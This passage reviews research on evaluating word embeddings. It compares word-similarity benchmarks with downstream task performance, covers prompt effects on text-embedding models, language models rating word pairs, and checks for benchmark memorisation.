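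Both figures are less reliable than they look. On chunking, the best and worst models are only 0.22 points apart, and the program scores 93.78 without any vectors, so the models' ranking depends on tiny differences. On film reviews, much of the agreement comes from the two weakest models, which are the bottom two on both measures. Among the other four, ρ is 0.80, and random orderings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six. A classifier that uses only word counts from each review scores 88.90, far above every set of vectors.

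*Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) later reused these six models with a new test, finding the odd word out in a group. It reported that results on this test had correlations above 0.97 with the film-review scores and little or no correlation with the chunking scores. This adds little independent support for the earlier findings because the models and task scores are the same.

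### Word frequency in the vectors

Schnabel and colleagues also found that word vectors contain information about word frequency, which may explain part of the mismatch. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a word's vector alone whether the word was frequent or rare, moving the dividing line from 100 occurrences to 50,000. They first scaled all vectors to the same length so that the classifier could not use length. The classifier did better than chance for all six models. For GloVe and TSCCA, it was almost always right with the line at 1,000 occurrences or lower, although GloVe has separate parameters that should absorb the effect of frequency.

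They then listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every word in WordSim-353. In Collobert and Weston's vectors, a word's position among the neighbours was strongly related to how common it was:

nn-rank ≈ 1000 · corpus-rank^0.17

The formula cannot be right as printed. The most common word has a corpus rank of 1, so the formula puts every neighbour at position 1,000 or beyond, but the experiment stopped at 1,000. The two ranks were probably swapped. If so, the thousandth neighbour's average frequency rank is about three times the nearest neighbour's, which means that nearer neighbours tend to be more common words.

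Faruqui and colleagues interpreted the formula differently, as relating a word's frequency to its neighbours' frequency, and concluded that words of similar frequency lie too close together. An average over all the words looked up cannot show that. The classifier is better evidence for their conclusion, because it could succeed only if the vectors of frequent words have something in common.

Frequency can affect a word-pair score without affecting a task in the same way. Cosine similarity uses fixed weights for the dimensions, so any frequency information in the vectors affects the score. A program trained for a task learns how much weight to give each dimension and can ignore frequency information that doesn't help. Other measures that use the vectors directly have the same problem as cosine similarity. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency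 of Gender Bias Metrics* that measures of gender bias based on skip-gram and GloVe vectors tend to detect male bias in frequent words.

### Nine window sizes

The best-known negative result comes from Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. They trained nine skip-gram models on 3.8 billion words, varying only the context window, from 1 to 30 words. They then used each set of vectors in a small neural network for tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition. The vectors stayed fixed while the network trained, which preserved the differences between them.

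Scores on all three tasks were highest with the narrowest context window. As the window widened from 1 to 30, chunking fell from 0.914 to 0.860, tagging from 0.969 to 0.953 and named-entity recognition from 0.852 to 0.837, while scores on most word-pair benchmarks rose.

| Benchmark | Score, window 1 | Score, window 30 | ρ with chunking | ρ with tagging | ρ with named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
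| WordSim-353 | 0.621 | 0.698 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.75 |
| MC-30 | 0.702 | 0.814 | −0.87 | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| MEN | 0.671 | 0.724 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.84 |
| MTurk-287 | 0.607 | 0.652 | −0.57 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.589 | 0.593 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Rare Words | 0.378 | 0.395 | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.19 |
| YP-130 | 0.398 | 0.482 | −0.82 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

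The correlations here are recalculated from the paper's scores because its correlation table contains errors. The table repeats the MTurk-287 row for Rare Words and gives the correlation between YP-130 and tagging as −0.50 instead of −0.88. The discussion also attributes MTurk-771's positive correlations to MTurk-287. These errors don't change the main result that six of the eight benchmarks correlate negatively with all three tasks. Chiu and colleagues say that picking one of these models at random would be better than using any of those six benchmarks to choose.

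One proposed explanation for the SimLex-999 result is that it is the only benchmark in the comparison that separates similarity from relatedness. Labelling words depends more on a word's function in the sentence than on its topic, so narrow context windows suit both the three labelling tasks and SimLex-999.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Chiu and colleagues checked the two subsets of WordSim-353 and found that widening the window from 1 to 30 raised the relatedness score by 11 points and the similarity score by 3. The larger gain for relatedness fits the explanation, but the similarity score rose too. Raters for MC-30 and YP-130 also judged similarity, and scores on both lists have strong negative correlations with task results. These two lists are very short, and Hill and colleagues doubt that the similarity subset tests similarity. The explanation may still be right, but the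 table doesn't establish it.

A bigger problem is that the models differ only in window size, and the task scores fall almost steadily as the window grows. Any benchmark whose scores also fall steadily will correlate with the tasks at nearly 1, and any whose scores rise steadily will correlate at nearly −1. The nine models therefore support only the finding that skip-gram scores higher with narrow windows on both SimLex-999 and the labelling tasks. They don't show that SimLex-999 is a good way to choose between skip-gram and GloVe, or between 100 and 300 dimensions.

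### Sixty models and twenty-one properties

In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) compared 60 models that combine three methods (GloVe, CBOW and skip-gram), four ways of defining a word's context and five vector lengths from 25 to 500. All the models that use ordinary windows have a window of two words. They tested the models on 14 datasets, consisting of eight downstream tasks, five word-pair benchmarks and a set of analogies.

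Rogers and colleagues did not find the exception that Chiu and colleagues had reported. SimLex-999, like the other word-pair benchmarks, correlated only weakly with the three labelling tasks (tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition). The benchmarks did correlate with the other five tasks: classifying the relation between two nouns, separating opinions from plot summaries, judging the sentiment of sentences and of whole reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Rogers and colleagues call this a "crucial finding" because earlier studies had concentrated on labelling tasks and tested few models, nine in one study and five in another.

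To explain the split, they examined the neighbours of 908 words in each model. For *color*, a model trained on grammatical links lists *colors*, *coloration* and *hue* near the top, while fastText, which builds vectors from parts of words, lists strings such as *$color* and *barcolor*. A program used WordNet and Wiktionary to measure 21 properties of these neighbours, including how many are synonyms, share the word's part of speech or are rare.

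Models did well on the word-pair benchmarks and on the five tasks that depend more on meaning when many of a word's neighbours had some dictionary relation to it. Performance on the labelling tasks instead tracked three grammatical properties, namely how many neighbours shared the word's form, derivation or part of speech. Models with more low-frequency words among the neighbours generally did better across the benchmarks and tasks, which fits the concern about frequency.

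No single property of a word-embedding model is enough to predict its results on language tasks. In a comparison of 500-dimensional vectors, GloVe's neighbours share the target word's part of speech more often than any other model's, yet GloVe scores lowest on part-of-speech tagging, with 83.8 against 87.9 for skip-gram. It trails skip-gram by twelve points on chunking, but by only half a point on the sentiment of whole reviews.

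The correlations pool all 60 models, and longer vectors may well score higher on both benchmarks and tasks. That would produce a correlation even if the benchmarks were no help in choosing between two models of the same length. With 21 properties and 14 datasets, there are also 294 correlations, and about 15 would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance.

### The same benchmark and task with other models

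In *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected to Chiu and colleagues' design because people rarely choose between models that differ only in window size. They trained six models on the same copy of Wikipedia with default settings: skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe, fastText, ngram2vec (which also uses short phrases as contexts) and Dict2vec (which also learns from dictionary definitions). They scored these on 13 word-pair benchmarks and five kinds of task: the three labelling tasks plus sentiment analysis and English–French translation.

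For chunking, they used the same data and network as Chiu and colleagues. On WordSim-353, the six models rank in the order ngram2vec, skip-gram, Dict2vec, fastText, CBOW, GloVe. The chunking order is the same except that fastText and Dict2vec change places, so ρ is 0.94. Chiu and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.90 between the same benchmark and task, so changing the set of models reversed the correlation.

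The positive correlation is also uncertain. For their correlation analysis, Wang and colleagues added two downloaded models and made a second version of all eight using variance normalisation. They report that across these sixteen models, no benchmark correlated highly with any of the three labelling tasks.

Even a perfectly conducted study of this size is imprecise. A standard approximation for the 95 per cent interval around a correlation *r* from *n* models is

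tanh( artanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3) )

The table applies it to an observed correlation of 0.5, using the numbers of models in five of these studies.

| Study | Models | Interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues | 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 9 | −0.25 to 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| *Just Rank* (2022), discussed below | 38 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
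| Rogers and colleagues | 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The formula assumes Pearson correlations and independently chosen models. Variants of one method are not independent, so the true intervals are wider. Weak correlations are as uncertain as strong ones. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) scored 17 sets of vectors covering English, Italian and Danish, and reported that word similarity correlated at 0.386 with document classification and 0.007 with parsing. The paper calls this poor, but the interval around 0.386 runs from −0.12 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be zero or large enough to be useful.

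### EvalRank

Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, propose a different use for the human ratings. A word-pair benchmark tests the whole ordering, including whether one unrelated pair is less related than another. They argue that most applications need only highly similar words to lie close together and other words to lie farther apart.

Their test, EvalRank, keeps only the top-rated quarter of the pairs in 13 word-pair benchmarks. Counting each pair in both directions gives 5,514 pairs. For each one, a program sorts about 22,000 background words by their cosine with the first word and records the position of the second. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank:

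MRR = (1/*m*) Σ 1/rank

Here *m* is the number of pairs. If three partners rank 1st, 4th and 20th, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 0.43. A variant uses the share of partners ranked in the top three, which is 1/3 in this example.

To see which tests predict task results, Wang, Kuo and Li took 19 downloadable sets of vectors and made a second version of each with a post-processing step that spreads the vectors more evenly in all directions. They scored these 38 models on nine word-pair benchmarks, on EvalRank and on ten sentence-classification tasks. They represented each sentence only by its words' vectors, ignoring word order. The table gives Spearman correlations for four of the tasks.

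| Test | Citation purpose | Film-review sentences (SST2) | Question type | Sentence pairs (SICK-E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| MEN | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Rare Words | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| EvalRank (MRR) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

EvalRank correlates best with results on most of the ten tasks, though MEN does better on sentence pairs. The word-pair benchmarks also have some predictive value. *Just Rank* counts a correlation above 0.6 as strong and says that only Rare Words reaches that level, on one task, but its table shows all nine benchmarks above 0.6 on citation purpose. The claim is true only for the higher threshold of 0.8.

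Some of EvalRank's lead probably comes from tuning. Wang, Kuo and Li chose cosine over a measure based on straight-line distance because it correlated better with the downstream tasks, then used the same tasks to show EvalRank's advantage. With the distance measure, EvalRank's correlations drop to 0.77 on citation purpose, below MTurk-771, and to 0.82 on film-review sentences, level with Rare Words. Half of the ten tasks also concern opinions or sentiment, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

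### Rare Words as worst and best predictor

The two papers by Bin Wang and Kuo disagree about the Rare Words benchmark. In 2019, they and their colleagues found it less effective than expected and advised leaving it out unless an application needs rare words. In 2022, *Just Rank* found it to be the best predictor among nine word-pair benchmarks on seven of the ten tasks. *Just Rank* says this result confirms the 2019 finding about the quality of the word pairs, but does not mention that paper's advice.

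The two studies use different correlations, Pearson's in 2019 and Spearman's in 2022, and the choice can matter. In 2019, CBOW's translation score is far worse than any other model's (a perplexity of 102, where lower is better and the others range from 78 to 84). Because of that one value, WordSim-353 and translation correlate at only 0.52 by Pearson's measure but at 0.89 by Spearman's across the six models trained on Wikipedia. But the choice of correlation doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies, because Rare Words does badly in 2019 by both measures. Wang and colleagues classified a set of IMDb film reviews with two networks.

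| Benchmark | Chunking | Reviews, first network (CNN) | Reviews, second network (Bi-LSTM) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Rare Words | 0.46 | 0.23 | −0.32 | 0.58 |

The choice of models is a more likely cause. The six models from 2019 were trained on the same text, so a high score on Rare Words mainly reflects a method's special handling of rare words. Dict2vec scores highest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its dictionary, where rare words get as much attention as common ones. That advantage did little for chunking or sentiment. The 2022 models range from 25-dimensional vectors trained on Twitter to 300-dimensional ones trained on 840 billion words of web text. Among these, the models that do best on rare words are probably those with the most training text and the longest vectors, which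 also help a classifier.

Post-processing adds to the effect. In 2022 it raised the WordSim-353 score of 79 per cent of the models and the MEN score of 84 per cent, but it lowered the results of about 80 per cent on film-review sentences. Half of the 38 models are post-processed copies, so the benchmarks on which post-processing raises scores correlate less well with the film-review task. Post-processing has little effect on Rare Words scores (53 per cent improved). On sentence pairs, where post-processing helped 85 per cent of the models, MEN is the best predictor and Rare Words one of the worst. SimVerb-3500 doesn't fit this explanation, because post-processing affects its scores less than those of most benchmarks and it still predicts sentiment poorly.

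Wang, Kuo and Li checked for this problem in a parallel experiment on sentence vectors. Removing the post-processed models raised one sentence benchmark's correlation with a citation-purpose task from 0.30 to 0.64, and with an opinion task from 0.14 to 0.72. They did not repeat the check for word vectors, so it is unknown how much of Rare Words' lead would remain without the post-processed models.

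The 2022 study also omits labelling, where the 2019 study found word meaning least useful, and translation, where it found word meaning most useful. Neither result about Rare Words is an error, but neither holds for the benchmark in general. There is some reason to look at Rare Words when choosing among downloaded vectors for classifying sentences, but little when comparing methods on a fixed text.

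### Tasks in place of word pairs

Faruqui and colleagues conclude that word-pair tests can mislead and that, until something better exists, researchers should compare vectors on the downstream task they care about. Vectors trained for a task may work better if they ignore everyday similarity. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, benefits from treating *cat* and *man* alike because both are nouns, but a word-pair benchmark penalises this. Benchmarks also assume one meaning per word. WordSim-353 rates *bank* and *money* at 8.5 out of 10, which counts against a model whose vector for *bank* also reflects the riverbank sense.

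Part of their case is weaker than they suggest. They cite Schnabel and colleagues as evidence that word-pair scores do not correlate strongly with performance on tasks such as sentiment analysis, but sentiment analysis was the task on which that study ranked the models in nearly the same order as word-pair scores did.

Downstream tasks don't give one ranking either. Schnabel and colleagues found that six models ranked differently on chunking and film reviews, and they advise against using any task as a proxy for general quality. Even within one task, such as sentiment analysis, the best set of vectors can depend on the network that performs it. In the 2019 study, two networks classified the IMDb reviews, and their rankings of the six sets of vectors correlate at −0.20. Dict2vec came second with one network and last with the other.

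Downstream tasks can also be bad at telling models apart. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Turkish* (2024) found that the same two sets of vectors performed best on word-level tests and on three downstream tasks. The gaps between models were smaller on the downstream tasks, and the paper concludes that word-level tests distinguish the models better.

Faruqui and colleagues accept that tasks rank vectors differently and say this is "not necessarily a problem", because different vectors capture information that is useful for different purposes. This answer works for someone with a particular task in mind, who can test vectors on that task. It doesn't help someone who publishes vectors for unknown users, the case for which Hill and colleagues recommended a similarity benchmark.

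A more limited use of benchmarks is to choose one that tests the relation a task depends on. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) compared topic models, programs that group words into themes, on three tasks. A model's similarity score predicted results only on a search task that depends on synonyms, while its relatedness score predicted results only on event monitoring and retrieving documents by category. The gap between the two scores predicted results on all three. A model that leaned strongly towards the relation a task depends on did better than one that scored high on both, which is another reason not to average SimLex-999 with WordSim-353.

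### Predicting human judgements for their own sake

*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) maintains that without a downstream task, testing word vectors directly "has little value in itself". That is true if the vectors are a component of some other system. But psychologists often want a model of how people represent meaning, and then the goal is to predict human behaviour. Rubenstein and Goodenough collected their ratings for a similar purpose in 1965. *Just Rank* criticises similarity ratings but still accepts them as a test of how well a model imitates human perception.

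Psychologists can use response times instead of ratings, which depend on instructions and scales. In a lexical decision experiment, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They tend to recognise *rat* faster just after seeing *mouse*, an effect called semantic priming. Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, tested whether cosines from two older count-based models, LSA and HAL, predict these response times. In their first experiment, only HAL's cosines had a significant effect, and in the second, both models' cosines did.

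*The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* compares ten models on priming. Five learn from text (word2vec, GloVe, fastText, LSA and HAL), three use taxonomies, including WordNet, and two describe concepts by people's experience of them. Because the models' predictions overlap, the researchers used partial correlations, which measure what one model explains after allowing for the others. They also collected new ratings of similarity and association for every word pair, since *mouse* might prime *cheese* by association alone. Similarity of experience was the main driver of priming. For a psychologist, this is a finding about how people process words, and it would hold even if the experience-based vectors were useless for chunking.

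## Modern text-embedding models scored on single words

Most of the vectors compared so far come from a fixed table with one row per word, so an evaluator only has to look up the vector for a word such as *dog*. Text-embedding models, offered by OpenAI, Cohere, Voyage AI and others, instead turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. Search systems use these vectors to find passages close in meaning to a query.

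A text-embedding model computes a new vector for every input. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a neural network in which each token affects how the others are represented. It then combines the results into one vector. Developers of open-source models often train them on pairs of sentences, pulling the vectors of matching sentences together and pushing the rest apart. The commercial developers do not disclose their training methods.

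Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, gives two reasons why a single word is an odd input for a text-embedding model. A model trained on sentences has seen few one-word texts. Many models also encode *dog* differently at the start of a text than after a space, which is how the word usually appears in a sentence.

### Seven models and eight inputs

Ranjan gave each word to seven models in eight forms. One is the bare word. Three add only spaces, before the word, after it or on both sides. The other four add a short prompt: "the word dog", "word: dog", "meaning: dog" and "Represent the semantic concept: dog". Ranjan scored the models with the usual cosine similarity and Spearman's ρ. In the table, "best" is the highest score from any form other than the bare word.

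| Model | SimLex-999, bare | SimLex-999, best | WordSim-353, bare | WordSim-353, best | MEN, bare | MEN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.836 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.723 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.855 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.738 | 0.819 |
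| Voyage AI voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.587 | −0.078 | 0.715 | 0.096 | 0.826 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.567 | 0.356 | 0.542 | 0.439 | 0.708 |

With a prompt, every model scores higher on every benchmark. The gains run from 1 to 28 points for six of the models and from 66 to 79 for voyage-3. Voyage-3 ranks third on MEN with a prompt, but someone who tested it on bare words, as one would test word2vec, would conclude that its vectors contain almost nothing about word meaning.

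Five of the seven models change rank on SimLex-999, where the Cohere model stays first, and six change rank on MEN, where the larger OpenAI model stays first. On WordSim-353, all-mpnet-base-v2 drops from first to third, the bottom two models swap places, and a tie for second place breaks. Across the three benchmarks, 17 of the 63 head-to-head comparisons reverse.

Some of the new leads are too small to mean much. The larger OpenAI model beats BGE by 0.6 points on WordSim-353, but when two models' scores correlate at 0.9, a lead there may have to be as much as 3.9 points to pass Steiger's test. Its 1.9-point lead on MEN would pass even if the top two models' scores correlated at only 0.7.

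Ranjan's summary table of prompted scores differs from the full results in two places. It lists 0.76 instead of 0.744 for the smaller OpenAI model on WordSim-353, and 0.80 instead of 0.759 for the Cohere model on MEN. The table above uses the scores from the full results.

### Whether one prompt suits all three benchmarks

The comparison is fairer when every model gets the same input. The next table shows which model leads with each input, and in how many of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark that input beats the bare word.

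| Input | SimLex-999 leader | WordSim-353 leader | MEN leader | Beats the bare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare word | Cohere, 0.600 | all-mpnet, 0.744 | OpenAI large, 0.784 | – |
| "the word …" | Cohere, 0.641 | BGE, 0.763 | BGE, 0.787 | 17 of 21 |
| "word: …" | Cohere, 0.689 | BGE, 0.805 | BGE, 0.819 | 19 of 21 |
| "meaning: …" | OpenAI small, 0.671 | OpenAI large, 0.774 | OpenAI small, 0.836 | 19 of 21 |
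| "Represent the semantic concept: …" | Cohere, 0.692 | OpenAI large, 0.811 | OpenAI large, 0.855 | 15 of 21 |

No prompt helps every model on all three benchmarks. The longest prompt produces the highest score on each benchmark, but it lowers the score in six cases. It raises the Cohere model's score by nine points on SimLex-999 but lowers it by almost seven on WordSim-353, and it lowers all three scores for all-mpnet-base-v2. Ranjan says this prompt gives the best results for most models, which is true on SimLex-999 (four of seven) but not on WordSim-353 or MEN (two of seven each).

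The best prompt is often more consistent within a single model, and four of the seven models have the same best prompt on all three lists. Of these, voyage-3 and the larger OpenAI model do best with the longest prompt, the smaller OpenAI model with "meaning:", and BGE with "word:".

Ranjan thinks the prompts work mainly by signalling that the model should represent the word's meaning. The Qwen results fit this poorly. Putting a space before the bare word, with no prompt, raises Qwen's SimLex-999 score from 0.286 to 0.495, about three-quarters of its total gain, and its best inputs on WordSim-353 and MEN add only spaces to the word. The same space lowers the larger OpenAI model's WordSim-353 score by 17 points. A prompt with no relevant meaning would have helped to separate the explanations, but none of the eight inputs includes one.

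### A hidden setting, chosen on the test pairs

Like the word2vec hyperparameters that Levy and colleagues identified, the prompt can determine how models rank, but a table that names only the model leaves it out. Ranjan wrote the prompts by hand and picked the best one for each model on each benchmark using the same word pairs that produced the reported score, which is tuning on the test data. BGE, all-mpnet-base-v2 and the Cohere model ignore extra spaces, so Ranjan had five different inputs to choose from for each of them and eight for each of the other four models.

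The full results allow a rough check on how much this matters, by picking each model's input on MEN alone and using it on the other two benchmarks. The scores of the two OpenAI models, voyage-3 and BGE do not change, because their best input is the same on all three. The Cohere model and all-mpnet-base-v2 lose at most 0.9 points. Qwen loses 9.3 points on SimLex-999, from 0.567 to 0.474, and 0.4 on WordSim-353. The order of the models stays the same on both benchmarks, apart from a tie for third on WordSim-353. Most of the improvement would therefore remain if the inputs were chosen on a separate benchmark, and only Qwen's SimLex-999 score depends heavily on choosing the input with the test data.

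A model's benchmark scores also depend on how similarity is computed from it. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) tests BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. With cosine similarity, BERT scores 0.59 on MEN, 0.54 on WordSim-353 and 0.39 on SimLex-999. The paper's alternative trains a classifier to recognise which word a BERT vector came from, and treats two words as similar if the classifier tends to confuse them. This raises the scores to 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports 0.581 for BERT on SimLex-999, which is 0.19 above the cosine score in the first paper. The two papers may have used different versions of BERT or extracted its vectors differently, but tables that label the model only "BERT" would not show this.

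### Against the older vectors

Ranjan compares the prompted models with older vectors, whose scores come from earlier work. LexVec, from 2016, compresses a table of counts. Numberbatch combines text with ConceptNet, a hand-built network of facts about words.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastText | 0.42 | – | 0.81 |
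| LexVec | 0.48 | – | 0.81 |
| Numberbatch | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Best text-embedding model, bare word | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Best text-embedding model, best input | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The improvement on SimLex-999 is large and does not depend on the prompts. Five of the seven models beat LexVec with the bare word. On MEN, no model reaches fastText's 0.81 with the bare word, but four pass it with their best input. Numberbatch is still ahead on WordSim-353 and level on MEN. MEN also leaves little room for further improvement. According to *Rethinking Word Similarity*, the average ratings of two annotators who rated all 3,000 pairs correlate at 0.84 with MEN's gold ratings, slightly below the larger OpenAI model's 0.855.

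The old and new rows differ in much more than the kind of model. The new vectors have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, while word2vec and GloVe vectors usually have 300. Each new model also had up to eight attempts at every list, while the old vectors had one, so the tuning is uneven, as it was in the 2014 comparison.

The training data differs too. Ranjan calls the text-embedding models "pure" because they use no knowledge graph, but some open-source models learn from SNLI and MNLI, collections of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Training that pushes contradictory sentences apart could teach a model about opposites, much as the antonym lists did for counter-fitted vectors. That would help most on SimLex-999, where the gain over older vectors is largest. The comparison with word2vec, which learned from unlabelled text,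 would then partly be a comparison of training data.

Ranjan's claim to the highest SimLex-999 score of any pure embedding method is also doubtful. Eleven months earlier, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* had reported 0.705 with cosine similarity, using vectors from a large language model that was first given 48 examples of descriptions matched with words. Those examples are also a kind of prompt, and a much longer one.

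### Asking a language model for the rating

A language model can also rate a pair of words directly, without comparing their vectors. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 nearly the same instructions that the human raters had received. Its ratings correlate with the human averages at 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on SimVerb-3500. GPT-4 agrees with the average more closely than a typical human rater does on SimLex-999 (where the typical rater's correlation is 0.78), but less closely on SimVerb-3500.

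Brans and Bloem (2026), in *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*, compare cosine similarity with direct ratings by language models on 1,888 Dutch word pairs that 100 native speakers had rated for similarity. With cosine similarity, fastText scores highest at 0.485, and multilingual BERT scores 0.208. With direct rating, GPT-4 scores 0.761, DeepSeek-V3 0.753 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.722. Static vectors and direct ratings were not tested on the same task, because the language models were instructed which relation to judge and a cosine cannot take instructions into account.

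Prompt wording matters at least as much for language models that rate word pairs as it does for embeddings. In *Early Findings in Using LLMs to Assess Semantic Relations Strength*, dos Santos and Leal (2024) asked four language models to rate pairs from several English similarity lists. The average correlation was 0.55 with a terse request for a number from 1 to 5, 0.79 with an explanation of each number, and 0.90 with instructions adapted from SimLex-999. On MTurk-287, one model's correlation was −0.14, 0.96 and 0.34 with three different prompts.

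Later studies found smaller but still useful effects. Snelder, Huang and Bloem (2026), in *Prompting Instruction-tuned LLMs for Semantic Similarity Values*, used the Dutch, English and Mandarin versions of SimLex-999 and got better results by asking about one pair at a time. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, DeepSeek-V4's correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.828 to 0.879 when it gave two sentences of reasoning before the score rather than after it. With that prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher than DeepSeek-V4 on similarity (0.885 to 0.879) and lower on relatedness (0.815 to 0.837), so counting wins across the two would give a tie.

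Snelder and colleagues report that language models, like word vectors, have difficulty separating similarity from relatedness. GPT-4 rated the antonyms in SimVerb-3500 as more similar than people did, by 2.53 points on the rating scale, and some of its largest errors on SimLex-999 were pairs such as *south* and *north*.

### Whether the models have seen the ratings

The word pairs in WordSim-353, MEN and SimLex-999 have been on the web for years, along with their gold ratings. A language model trained on web text may have had both in its training data. If so, a high score could reflect memorization. This would be a more direct problem than with the thesauri, which contained some of the benchmark pairs but not the ratings.

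dos Santos and Leal tested seven models for this in three ways, ten times for each dataset:

1. Give the model a dataset's name and date, and ask for some of its pairs.
2. Show the model some pairs from the dataset, and ask for others.
3. Show the model some pairs, ask for ratings, and count those that match the published values exactly.

The models could often list real word pairs from WordSim-353, RG-65, MC-30 and MEN when given the dataset's name. They mostly failed the second test and did worst on the third. Dos Santos and Leal conclude that the models know very little about the datasets.

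The third test is too strict to fully support that conclusion. A model could benefit from remembering roughly which pairs scored high without reproducing any exact score. SimLex-999 was also among the four datasets with the most exact matches. Models do memorise some published test material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 language models could accurately recall the items of four widely used psychological questionnaires, identify how they are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

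Trott's evidence against leakage is strongest for a dataset that came out after GPT-4's training, in which people rated how much a word's sound or form resembles its meaning. GPT-4's ratings correlate with those at 0.59, at least as high as the agreement among people. This shows that GPT-4 can approximate human ratings that were not in its training data, but leakage could still have raised its SimLex-999 score, since that list came out in 2014. The errors on antonyms are some evidence against this, because a model that had memorized the SimLex-999 ratings would have given *south* and *north* a low rating.

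New ratings are a better test. *PAP900* (2024) is the kind of dataset Dos Santos and Leal planned, with 900 pairs of Portuguese words for emotions. At least 30 people rated each pair for both similarity and relatedness. *Can a Large Language Model Replace Humans at Rating Lexical Semantic Relations* (2026) used it alongside older English and Portuguese lists to check whether models had already seen the ratings, and reports that the models' ratings correlate strongly with human ones. The check works only for models whose training text predates the dataset's release.

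Collecting new ratings for old word pairs gives less protection against memorisation. Brans and Bloem's Dutch ratings correlate at 0.73 with the English ratings for the same benchmark. A model that had memorised the English ratings and could translate would therefore score about 0.73 on the Dutch list, close to GPT-4's 0.761, without judging the word pairs.

The risk from memorised ratings is different for text-embedding models, and Ranjan did not test for it. These models return a vector, so memorised ratings could raise a model's score only by moving the words' vectors closer together or farther apart. That could happen if a developer trained on the benchmark pairs, or on synonym lists that cover them. Outsiders cannot check the commercial models' training data, and Ranjan warns that the companies may change the models over time, so the published scores may not be reproducible.
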